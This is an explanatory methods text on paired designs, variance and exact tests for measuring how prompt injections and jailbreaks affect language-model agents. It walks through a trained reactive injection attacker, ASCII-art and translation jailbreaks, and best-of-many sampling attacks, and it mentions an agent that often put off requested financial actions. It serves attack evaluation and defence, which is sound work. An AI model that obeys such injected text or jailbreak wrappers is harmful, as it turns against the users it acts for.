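# Paired experimental designs and exact tests for comparing attacked and clean model runs

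## Attacked runs, clean runs and the statistics of a pair

A paired experiment applies two treatments to the same units and compares the results unit by unit. Evaluators of AI systems use it to measure how an attack affects a language model or an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account. The evaluator sets each task twice, once without an attack (the clean run) and once with an attacker's text or action present and everything else unchanged (the attacked run). A run, or episode, is one complete attempt at one task and ends in a score. A clean run and an attacked run of the same task, matched as closely as the system allows, make a pair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats pairing as a property of the experiment and the choice of test as a later step. An evaluator who has kept only two overall pass rates cannot reconstruct the pairs.

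In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, hoping that the model will obey them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes this weakness to the lack of separation between developers' instructions and outside data, which reach the model in one combined input.

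A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user, and no third party's document is involved. The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). An earlier edition classified jailbreaking under prompt injection, and Willison's January 2024 blog post *Adversarial Machine Learning* called this a misclassification. The distinction matters little for a paired design, because an evaluator can add or remove either kind of attack without changing the underlying request.

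### Choosing the outcome

Evaluators score task completion, which is whether the run achieved what the user asked for, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal came about. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates office, Slack, travel and banking accounts and uses separate code to check the user's task and the attacker's goal. Its "benign utility" is task completion in clean runs, and its "targeted attack success rate" is the attack success rate as defined above. Its "utility under attack" is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. A drop from benign utility to utility under attack therefore combines tasks the agent failed with tasks it completed while also doing some of the attacker's work.

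Attack success alone doesn't show whether an agent can still complete its tasks. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards, add-on components meant to stop injections, on AgentDojo tasks. One guard cut attack success from 16 to 4 of 64 attacked runs, but also cut clean task completion from 23 to 13 of 32. Another cut attack success to 2 of 64, and the agent still completed 22 of the 32 clean tasks. A fixed text-pattern filter stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 18 of 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. An agent can also appear to resist attacks when it is simply not acting. In the experiments for *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but the traces showed that it had often put off financial actions because the request was underspecified. The experimenters switched to a prompt that told the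 agent to proceed without asking.

The choice of outcome also determines which comparison is worth making. A targeted attacker wants something specific that the user's task does not call for. In one of the test sets in *Render Before Reading*, every attacker goal is a tool call unrelated to the task, and an agent that never sees the injection has no reason to make that call. In *Silent Egress* (2026), the agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 clean runs. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) included a case only if the model chose a safe action when no attack was present, and all 510 cases qualified. Against a baseline of zero, even a modest number of attack successes will be statistically significant, but the test then establishes only that agents do not pursue the attacker's goal unprompted, which was already clear from the attack success rate. A few clean runs are still useful as a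 check on the scoring code. Jailbreaks are a partial exception, because a model may comply with a forbidden request in its plain form, and the evaluator has to measure how often.

Two comparisons are informative: task completion in clean runs versus attacked runs, and attack success with a defence versus without it. In the second comparison, both runs in a pair are attacked, so neither rate is zero by construction. *ASPI* (2026) uses a variant of the second design, comparing, on matched cases, an injection that arrives in a tool's output with one that arrives in the answer to a clarifying question the agent asked.

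The evaluator should settle all this before looking at any results. Someone who tests both outcomes at a 5% false-alarm rate and reports whichever looks better may have a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, warns that choosing what to present based on the results severely compromises their interpretation unless readers are told about the choice and its basis.

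### The running example: 450 pairs of web-agent runs

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, October 2026) trained web agents to withstand injections and released enough counts to reconstruct a full paired table. Its benchmark has 150 form-filling tasks. Each page contains the records and rules that determine the answer. The agent must enter the right values, press the right button, leave two protected fields alone and avoid "Save draft" and "Reset all".

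A language model, WebWorld-14B, simulates the website by predicting the next page after each action. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent completed the task. The agent in the running example is the untrained "base" version, Qwen3.5-4B. It attempted every task under three seeds, which makes 450 clean runs, and then did the same with an attacker present.

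The attacker is also a language model, which Hashmi and colleagues trained to turn successful runs into failures. The example uses the first saved version, Adv v1. Before each new page, the attacker receives the current page and the agent's chosen action, then either waits or requests an injection, which the simulator incorporates into the next page. It can request at most one injection per run. In a run with a later version of the attacker, the base agent clicked "Reset all" as an injected notice instructed. The outcome here is task completion, because Hashmi and colleagues did not measure whether the attacker achieved any goal more specific than preventing it.

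The base agent passed 114, 110 and 113 of the 150 tasks under the three seeds without an attacker, 337 in all. It passed 77, 80 and 73 when facing Adv v1, 230 in all. Completion therefore fell from 74.9% to 51.1%, but these totals don't show how many pairs changed in each direction. Among pairs whose clean run passed, the published share whose attacked run failed is 39.8%, which is enough to calculate all four cells of the paired table.

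- Clean pass, attacked fail: 39.8% of 337 is 134.1, so 134. (A count of 133 would round to 39.5% and 135 to 40.1%.)
- Both pass: 337 − 134 = 203.
- Clean fail, attacked pass: 230 − 203 = 27.
- Both fail: 450 − 203 − 134 − 27 = 86.

| | Attacked run passes | Attacked run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean run passes** | 203 | 134 (b) | 337 |
| **Clean run fails** | 27 (c) | 86 | 113 |
| **Total** | 230 | 220 | 450 |

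The derivation assumes that all 450 pairs have verdicts, and they do. Only one pair lacks a verdict across every local version of the agent and all three saved attackers, and that pair involves a different version of the agent.

Of the 450 pairs, 161 are discordant, meaning that their two runs disagree. In 134 of these (b), the clean run passed and the attacked run failed, and in the other 27 (c), the reverse happened. Completion therefore fell by (b − c)/450 = 107/450, or 23.8 percentage points. Hashmi and colleagues attribute the 27 reverse flips to run-to-run variation. If so, the same variation must also have produced some of the 134 losses, and the attack caused fewer than 134.

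A pass in this table means that a language model accepted the run after looking at simulated pages. In a real browser, where code checks the submitted form, the base agent completed 25.6% of the same tasks with no attacker present. Part of the gap arises because the browser rejects malformed actions that the simulator accepts. Nobody ran the attacks in the browser. The judge also reads the same pages as the agent, including the injected text, so an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues scored runs with code for this reason. Hashmi and colleagues did not verify that tasks remained feasible after the injection. Across seven versions of the agent, Adv v1 ordered an injection in only 81% of runs. The 23.8-point difference therefore measures the effect of facing this attacker, including runs with no injection, on judged completion in a simulated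 web.

### What a significance test reports

An agent can get different results when it repeats the same task. When CAISI repeated five hijacking attacks 25 times each, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%, because an attack that fails once may work on a later try. A difference between clean and attacked runs might therefore be due only to this variation, and a significance test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

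Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses. The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here that the coin is fair. In an attack study, it is some version of "the attack makes no difference". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. For a fair coin, ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 22 of them contain at least nine heads or at least nine tails, so p is 22/1,024, or about 0.021. An evaluator who fixed a cut-off of 0.05 in advance would reject the null hypothesis.

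The false-alarm rate is how often a procedure rejects a true null hypothesis. Power is how often it rejects a false one, and it depends on the size of the effect and the amount of data. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, a test at the 0.05 cut-off will reject the hypothesis that it is fair in only 38% of experiments with ten tosses, but in 80% of experiments with twenty.

The coin calculation is an exact test, meaning that its false-alarm rate stays at or below the cut-off at any sample size, provided the null hypothesis and the assumptions hold. Many familiar tests replace the counting with a bell curve, an approximation that is accurate only for large samples. Exact tests can lose some power on small counts because only a few p-values are possible. In ten tosses, eight heads gives p = 0.109 and nine gives 0.021, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of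 only 2.1%, which makes it less likely to detect a real effect.

Evaluators can check a test's false-alarm rate and its power to detect real effects on real agents. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared identical undefended agents that differed only in seed, so any significant difference had to be a false alarm. An exact McNemar test, the standard test for pass-or-fail pairs, found a significant difference in 3 of 52 comparisons, where a 5% rate would allow 2.6. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the comparisons share runs and are not independent. The paper also added artificial effects of known size. In one setting, the test detected the smallest effect in 4.6% of trials and an effect ten times as large in every trial.

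*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misinterpretations of p-values and related statistics. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2% chance of being true. Nor does a p-value of 0.40 show that an attack is harmless, because a small study of a damaging attack would often produce a p-value that high. The paper's more general point is that a p-value depends on all the assumptions behind the test together. If a provider updated the model between the clean and attacked runs, the p-value could be tiny even though the attack did nothing.

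### Two null hypotheses

"The attack makes no difference" can mean two things. The hypothesis of "no effect on any task" is that the attack leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged on every task. The weaker hypothesis of "no average effect" is that gains and losses cancel out across tasks. The first implies the second, but if an attack breaks twenty tasks and repairs twenty others, only the second is true.

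*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) has pass-or-fail results on 164 programming problems for a chain of cooperating agents, with and without malicious behaviour in the chain. The malicious behaviour broke some solutions and accidentally fixed others. The paper's null hypothesis is that b and c are equal in expectation, meaning that the malicious behaviour has no average effect. In one configuration with a small model, Gemma 3-4B, fixes outnumbered breakages (p = 0.021), but the result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One suggested explanation is that small models often lose track of the task even without an attack, and the malicious instructions happened to focus this one on the coding.

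A company that wants to know how much work it will lose to an attack needs to estimate the attack's average effect across tasks. If a security team wants to know whether planted text can influence the agent at all, it needs to test the stricter hypothesis that the attack changes nothing on any task. This hypothesis is also easier to test exactly, because if it is true, the labels "clean" and "attacked" are interchangeable within a well-matched pair.

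### The variance of a paired difference

A test checks for a difference. Measuring the size of that difference requires an estimate and a standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a pass rate of 75% on 150 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

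For the difference between two conditions, let A be the clean score on a task and B the attacked score, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formula for language-model evaluations:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the mean difference is the square root of the ratio of this variance to the number of pairs. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when A and B tend to be high or low on the same tasks. If the clean and attacked runs use separate sets of tasks, the covariance is zero, and so is the last term. If they use the same tasks, it is nearly always positive, because some tasks are harder than others and mostly stay harder under attack.

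Suppose half the tasks are easy, and an agent passes them 90% of the time in clean runs and 70% in attacked runs. The other half are hard, with pass rates of 30% and 10%. Suppose also that the two runs of each task are independent. Overall, the agent passes 60% of clean runs and 40% of attacked runs, so each variance is 0.24. Both runs of a pair pass with probability (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1)/2 = 0.33, whereas unrelated scores would give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The covariance is the difference, 0.09, so pairing reduces the variance of the difference in scores from 0.48 to 0.48 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.30. All of this reduction comes from the spread in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam, where a ten-point gap between two candidates means more if both sat the same paper, since neither can have drawn the easier questions.

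The web tasks vary in this way. The base agent passed 95 of the 150 tasks under all three seeds and 22 under none. If every task had the same 74.9% chance of passing, about 63 would have passed three times and only two or three would have failed three times. In the four-cell table, Var(A) is 0.188 and Var(B) is 0.250. The covariance is 203/450 − (337/450)(230/450) = 0.068, which lowers the variance of the difference from 0.438 to 0.301. Dividing by 450 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.6 points, against 3.1 without pairing. Both standard errors are probably too small, because they treat the 450 pairs of runs as independent even though each task was run under three seeds and fifty of the tasks are close variants of eight parent tasks.

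Pairing removes the variation that comes from question difficulty but leaves the random variation between runs, which Wang found is typically the larger part of what remains when two models answer the same questions. Pairing also reduces variance less when an attack drives almost all scores to zero, because those scores have little variance left to share with the clean ones. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports this effect for models tested on clean and degraded images. The paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance under digital corruptions, but the ratio approached one under the most extreme degradation, where almost no answers were correct.

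## Constructing a matched pair of runs

The evaluator can attribute a score difference within a pair to the attack only if nothing else differs between the two runs. If the attacked run uses a newer model, or a mailbox that an earlier run altered, its score reflects that change too, and no later analysis can separate the two effects.

### Holding everything else fixed

The evaluator starts by writing one configuration for both runs: the user's task, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the exact model version and sampling settings, the starting state of the environment, the step limit and the judge. The two runs should differ only in the attack. They can also share a random seed, though this matches them less closely than one might expect, as the next section explains.

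A configuration file doesn't reliably show what the model received. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs from each of six open models to train detectors for injected text. Their pipeline named four system prompts, but its configuration file defined only the default. AgentDojo uses the default for any undefined name, so every run had the same system prompt. That did no harm here, but if the fallback had affected only the attacked runs, they would have differed from the clean runs in their system prompt as well as in the attack. An evaluator can catch such errors by saving the full text of each request and comparing the two runs up to the point where the attack appears.

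Each run also needs a fresh copy of the environment. If the agent pays a bill in the clean run and the attacked run starts from the resulting state, the balance is lower and the bill is already paid, so the two runs have different tasks. Hashmi and colleagues opened a new browser context for every run when they tested their web agents in a real browser. Any files or memory that the agent keeps between sessions also need to be reset.

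The step limit has to be the same in both runs, but its value still affects the result. In the running example, a run stops after 12 actions. Across seven versions of the agent, 3.7% of clean runs used all 12, compared with 13.0% to 17.3% of runs against the three trained attackers. The attacked runs usually reached the limit because the agent repeated an entry or clicked a control that the injection had named. The agent might have recovered in some of these runs with more steps, so the measured drop in completion is specific to a 12-action limit.

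An environment simulated by a language model can't be held fully constant between runs, because the simulator receives the injection too. After one injected warning, the simulator responded to the agent's click on the submit button with a "Submission blocked" notice, which the agent passed on to the user. Of the pairs that passed in the clean run and failed in the attacked run, 13.4% had identical actions in both runs and differed only in the agent's final message. Measuring the agent alone requires an environment that runs on ordinary code.

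### Running order and exclusions

Suppose an evaluator completes all the clean runs on Monday and all the attacked runs on Tuesday. If the provider replaces the model overnight without announcing it, or heavy traffic on Tuesday causes more time-outs, the resulting change will look like an effect of the attack. The evaluator can prevent this by running the two members of each pair close together, tossing a coin to decide which goes first, and spreading the pairs over the whole period. An unannounced update then affects both conditions about equally, although it may still fall between the two runs of a few pairs and add noise.

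The risk is greatest with hosted models, because the provider controls the version. Hashmi and colleagues caution that this could happen with Kimi-K3, a hosted model they used as an additional attacker. They compared its results with clean runs reused from their main evaluation. Their agent ran locally with fixed weights, so the reuse matters less than it would for a hosted agent. In *ASCII Attack*, a study of jailbreaks disguised as ASCII art, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) served ten of their eleven models with several versions of the same software on two clusters. Such a mix does not bias a paired comparison if both runs of each pair use the same version. The team later repeated the experiment on a single cluster and found an effect in the same direction.

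Before the first run, the evaluator should also write down which failures to retry, which to score as failed tasks and which to exclude. These rules matter because an attack can cause technical failures. A time-out may come from an overloaded server or from an injection that has put the agent in a loop, so excluding every time-out would remove part of the attack's effect. Hashmi and colleagues retried only transport failures, such as a lost connection. If a failure justifies an exclusion, the evaluator should exclude both runs of the pair. Kale and Vishwanath dropped fewer than 2% of their runs, for time-outs and unparseable outputs. A loss that small can have little effect on most comparisons, but the evaluator should still report how many exclusions came from each condition.

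When some runs are excluded, bounds can show whether the exclusions could have changed the result. In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, Du (2026) studied wrong answers from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using passages found by a search step, and edited the passages to see which changes would repair the answers. To choose the cases before seeing any outcomes, Du sorted the eligible failures by a scrambled version of their identifiers and took the first 1,200. In 604 of these, the passages lacked some of the needed evidence. Four of the 604 failed a validity check when Du reran them, and adding the missing evidence repaired 197 of the other 600, or 32.8%. The repair rate would be 32.6% if all four counted as unrepaired and 33.3% if all four counted as repaired, so the exclusions have little effect on the result.

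### Choosing the clean counterpart

The evaluator also has to decide what the clean run contains in place of the attack. Each option answers a different question.

| Clean counterpart | What the difference measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Empty injection slot | The whole effect of adding the attacker's text | Cannot separate obedience from distraction |
| Harmless text of similar length in the same slot | The effect of the malicious instruction beyond that of extra text | Depends on which harmless text the evaluator picks |
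| Plain harmful request without the jailbreak wrapper | What the wrapper adds | The wrapper may also add information |
| Saved clean run, forked at the injection point | The effect of the injection from that point onwards | The restored state may be incomplete |

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo have slots in their emails and files for the attacker's text. Leaving these slots empty, or with their ordinary contents, is the natural choice for the clean run when measuring the total effect of an attack. It also provides a baseline for attack success. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested injections that told a model to do things such as reply in another language or use emoji. A model might do some of these unprompted, so Biswas also ran it on the same documents without injections and subtracted the rate at which it did them anyway.

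Two separately sampled runs can match closely up to the injection. Kale and Vishwanath checked this for four models by repeating the tool calls from each clean run with the slots filled. In 85–89% of pairs, the resulting prompt matched the prompt from the actual attacked run token for token (a token is a word or part of a word that a model reads as one unit). The models chose their tokens at random, so the two runs could have diverged at any step, but they usually reached the injection first. In the remaining 11–15%, the two prompts differed in more than the injection. After the agent reads the injection, the runs can diverge for any reason.

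**Harmless text in the slot.** An injection makes a tool's output longer and often gives it odd formatting. Either might confuse an agent that has no intention of obeying the attacker, and an empty slot can't reveal this. Kale and Vishwanath demonstrated the problem on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained one set of probes in the usual way, on attacked runs only, and then tested them on three harmless counterparts to the same attack at the same moment:

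- With no injection, the probes raised a false alarm in a median 80% of cases.
- With a harmless notice in the attacker's formatting, such as news of a rescheduled meeting, they did so in 98%.
- With a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, they did so in 90%.

The probes had therefore learned to respond to the stage of the conversation and to formatting as well as to injections. Training on clean runs and harmless notices reduced the three rates to 17%, 11% and 33%. The clean examples came from the same moments as the attacks, and this timing mattered. In a separate test, adding such examples cut false alarms on injection-free conversations from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number from other moments cut them only to 45%. These results are for a detector, but an agent could respond to the same irrelevant features.

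Du used sham passages for the same reason. Adding missing evidence lengthened the prompt by about 57 tokens on average, and deleting irrelevant passages shortened it by about 451. In a separate sample, Du compared these edits with sham edits that put unhelpful text of the same length in the same positions. Real evidence repaired 22.3 percentage points more of the failures than sham evidence did, and removing irrelevant passages repaired 10.1 points more than swapping them for other irrelevant text. In the main sample, which had no shams, the two edits repaired 32.8% and 13.6% of failures. The change in length might explain part of the gap between the samples, but they contained different questions, so subtracting one figure from the other would not measure the effect of length.

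An evaluator who can run each task three times can use both counterparts. The difference between the harmless-text run and the empty-slot run estimates distraction, and the difference between the attacked run and the harmless-text run estimates the effect of the malicious content. Drawing the harmless text from a pool of sentences, as Kale and Vishwanath did, keeps the result from depending on a single sentence.

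For a jailbreak, the natural counterpart is the same harmful request without the wrapper. Gu and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with ASCII characters, presented them as artwork and asked for "artistic feedback". They argue that a 60% success rate is evidence of an attack only if the model would have refused the plain request. Across eleven models and eight topics, their main judge rated 62% of replies to the disguised requests and 42% of replies to the plain ones harmful. The disguise therefore added 20 percentage points, about a third of its raw success rate.

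Even those 20 points do not measure the effect of the artistic disguise alone. The disguised prompts averaged 786 characters and the plain ones 81, because the disguised prompts also described a scene and listed the technical details requested. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would require a second control with the same information but no artwork, which they did not run.

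The wording of the plain request can matter as much as the attack. Plain requests drew more harmful verdicts than disguised ones for arson, by 3 points, and for chemical synthesis, by 9 points. The chemical questions were analytical in tone, and many models answered them at length, as a teacher might. Gu and colleagues call such controls soft jailbreaks. The wording also affected scores from StrongREJECT, which grades how fully a reply answers its prompt. On one sample of replies, the success rate measured by StrongREJECT was 34 points higher for the plain requests than for the disguised ones. The gap shrank to 10 points when Gu and colleagues had StrongREJECT grade the same replies against a more practical version of each question.

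### Forking a saved clean run

Forked replay makes the two runs share their opening steps exactly. Hashmi and colleagues used it to train their attacker:

1. The agent attempts the task several times with no attacker present, and the software saves the agent's and the simulator's histories at each step.
2. The judge decides which of these runs passed.
3. The software restores each saved run at the chosen injection point, with the same pending action, number of remaining steps and seed.
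4. The simulator adds the injection to the next page, the agent continues from there, and the judge scores the result.

The attacker's "success-flip" reward is the share of passing clean runs that fail after the injection, minus a penalty for repetitive attacks. If three clean runs passed and the injection made two of them fail, the reward would be 2/3 before the penalty. A flip counts only if a check finds the injection on the simulated page. Using only runs that passed when clean makes sense for training an attacker but distorts an evaluation, as explained in a later section.

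Hashmi and colleagues designed this reward so that the attacker would earn nothing for failures the agent makes on its own, but it only partly achieves this. Restoring the run does not restore the random state of the servers that run the models, so the agent could take a different path after the fork even without an injection. If it then failed, the attacker would still earn the reward. An evaluator can avoid this problem by forking twice from the same point, once with the injection and once without, and comparing the two continuations. Repeating both forks several times shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

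Snapshots can easily miss part of a state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots of a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. They used a scripted agent with no language model, so any divergence had to come from the environment. They restored 24 saved states from snapshots that matched byte for byte. At a 5% tool failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and at a 20% rate, 20 did. The snapshots did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the tool failures fell in different places. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored that position, all 24 runs matched the original.

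The mistake was easy to miss because five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another. Only comparing them with the original run, or with a state rebuilt by repeating all the earlier steps, revealed it. The final scores also matched in every case, so checking outcomes alone would have missed it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring and publishing how often an unedited restored run agrees with the original. Comparing two forks is still fair if both start from the same restored copy, but an evaluator who compares an attacked fork with the original clean run needs to know that the restoration was accurate.

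A fork measures the injection's effect at one point in one history, which is a narrower effect than two full runs measure. Twenty forks from a single clean run give a precise estimate for that history but provide little evidence about other tasks.

### Giving both sides the same number of attempts

Jailbreak studies often let the attacker try many times and count a request as a success if any reply is harmful. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

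1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time. Comparing 90 attacked attempts with a single clean one might therefore produce a large apparent effect for a wrapper that does nothing.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much repeated sampling alone raises the success rate. They sent 50 harmful requests to a small model, Llama 2-7B, without a jailbreak. With one reply per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. They then collected 100 replies to each request at an ordinary sampling temperature. A check for refusal phrases now gave a success rate of 100%, because every request had at least one reply with none of the listed phrases. A stricter judge, which assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing, gave 50%, and an informal manual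 review gave about 42%.

Some of the gap between 100% and 50% came from incoherent replies that contained no refusal. Taking the best of many replies also magnifies a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 100 harmless replies 87% of the time.

The same problem can arise with task completion. With no attacker present, the base web agent in the running example failed at least one of its three runs on 55 of the 150 tasks. An attacker who had three tries at each task and was credited with any failure would therefore appear to succeed on 37% of tasks without doing anything, and on 25% with one try.

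Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons fail for this reason. They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and both are measured validly. One of their examples is a study that reported 89% success for an attack that resamples the plain request under different settings, and 31% for GCG, which optimises a string of characters added to the prompt. The resampling attack had 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

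Chouldechova and colleagues also gave plain requests as many attempts as jailbreaks often get. A large survey of jailbreaks had reported 88% success for the best method against Llama 2-7B, based on roughly 50 attempts per request, but had tried each plain request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each plain request at a high temperature, at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. They used a different judge from the survey, so the five-point gap is not a reliable estimate of what the jailbreak adds. Even so, a baseline of 83% leaves little room for the jailbreak to improve on repeating the plain request.

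The simplest fair design is one attempt on each side. If the attack needs K attempts, the clean condition should also get K, with the same sampling settings and early-stopping rule. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting a single-attempt baseline as well. Equal numbers of replies don't guarantee equal effort, because some attacks also use other models or many steps of optimisation. The budget can also change which attack looks stronger. On another model, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 replies, while a fictional-story attack scored 32% with one. With at most five replies each, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

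An evaluator who drafts twenty injections while developing an attack, tests them all on the same tasks and reports the most damaging one has chosen it partly by luck. Running the chosen injection again on new pairs removes this selection bias.

### Judges that err differently on clean and attacked runs

Using the same judge for both runs does not ensure that it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected success rate in terms of the true rate α, the share of real successes that the judge accepts (TPR) and the share of failures that it wrongly accepts (FPR):

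Expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures, for a measured rate of 60%. On the second, it accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures, for a measured rate of 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

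In a pair, the attack can change the judge's error rates. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% under the refusal-phrase check but 2.7% under the stricter judge. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. A plain English request is unlikely to draw such a reply, so a paired comparison using the refusal-phrase check would show a large effect even though the model gave almost no harmful help. To detect this, the evaluator can have people label a sample of replies from each condition, without telling them which condition each reply came from, and report the judge's error rates for each condition.

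### When the attacker reacts to the run

With a fixed injection, every attacked run of a task contains the same malicious text. A reactive attacker, such as Adv v1 in the running example, writes its text after seeing the agent's latest action, so its words will vary between runs. Hashmi and colleagues note that using the same saved attacker then "matches the attacker, not the attack". The pair is still a valid way to measure how the agent performs when this attacker is present, compared with when it is absent. The attacker's model, instructions and number of permitted injections have to stay the same throughout.

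Adv v1 does not request an injection in every run. Across seven versions of the agent, the task completion rate was 54.1% in runs with a request and 73.2% in runs without one. This 19-point gap does not measure the effect of an injection, because the attacker chose when to act and may have acted more often in runs that were already going badly or had lasted longer. Keeping every pair in the analysis, including those with no injection, avoids this bias. To measure the effect of the injections themselves, an evaluator can make the attacker inject at a fixed step or fork the run when the attacker decides to act.

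When two agents are compared, a reactive attacker will write different injections for each. Replaying the injections recorded against the first agent gives both agents the same text, but the attacker cannot adapt to the second agent, which may look safer as a result. Letting the attacker react to each agent is closer to a real attack, but some of the difference between the agents may then come from differences in the injections. Hashmi and colleagues took the second approach with Kimi-K3, and task completion was 23.0% for the base agent and 30.7% for the fully trained one. The 7.7-point gain compares the agents against an attacker that responds to each of them, not on identical text.

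## Shared random seeds and the variation they do not control

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and a program called the sampler draws one at random. The sampler takes its random numbers from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the sampler seed. An evaluator can give both runs of a pair the same seed so that luck affects them equally and cancels out of the difference between their results. This is a standard technique for comparing simulations, called common random numbers. It works well when the two runs face nearly the same choices, but an attack changes those choices, and the software that serves the model adds variation that no seed controls.

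### How a seeded sampler picks a token

A common method is the Gumbel-max rule. For every token t in the vocabulary, the sampler takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes a noise value G(t) = −ln(−ln u). It adds this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the t with the largest ln p(t) + G(t)

Over many draws, each token is chosen in proportion to its probability. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, works this way, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025).

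Suppose a web agent is about to name one of three buttons, and each name is a single token. The table shows the same three noise values applied to three different sets of probabilities.

| Token | Noise | Original probability | Total | After a small change | Total | After a large change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit | 0.2 | 60% | −0.31 | 55% | −0.40 | 80% | **−0.02** |
| Save | 1.1 | 30% | **−0.10** | 33% | **−0.01** | 15% | −0.80 |
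| Reset | 0.4 | 10% | −1.90 | 12% | −1.72 | 5% | −2.60 |

The noise happens to favour "Save", which wins under the original probabilities and after the small change. A small change in the probabilities moves each total only a little, so it changes the winner only if two totals were almost equal. After the large change, "Submit" wins despite the noise.

The chance of agreement has a simple formula. Let p and q be the two sets of probabilities. For both runs to choose token i, its noise has to be high enough to beat every other token j under p and also under q, and the probability of this is

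1 / Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)

Adding this up over the three tokens gives 94.7%, which is how often runs with the original and slightly changed probabilities would pick the same token under shared noise. With separate noise for each run, they would agree 44.1% of the time. If an injection reversed the original probabilities, to 10%, 30% and 60%, agreement would be 40% with shared noise and 21% with separate noise.

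### Savings from shared noise in other comparisons

Corvelo Benz and colleagues used shared noise to compare different models on the same prompts, a method they call coupled generation. The method leaves each model's distribution of answers unchanged, so the expected difference in scores stays the same and only its variance changes. For questions with a single-token answer, they prove that the variance falls if the models are similar enough.

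In one experiment, Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Coupled generation reached the same estimation error as independent generation with 40% fewer samples. Across MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the programming problems of HumanEval, they report needing up to 75% fewer samples, with the largest reductions for the most similar models. When the models were very different, their scores had almost no correlation and coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

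The method suits multiple-choice questions because the whole answer can depend on a single draw, whereas longer answers have more opportunities to diverge. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, compared a small Qwen model with three versions of it saved during further training, using open-ended prompts with answers of up to 768 tokens. Sharing the token noise cut the standard error to 0.83–0.88 of its value under independent sampling, equivalent to using 23–32% fewer samples. Few complete answers were identical, so the number that needed scoring fell by only 2.2–6.5%.

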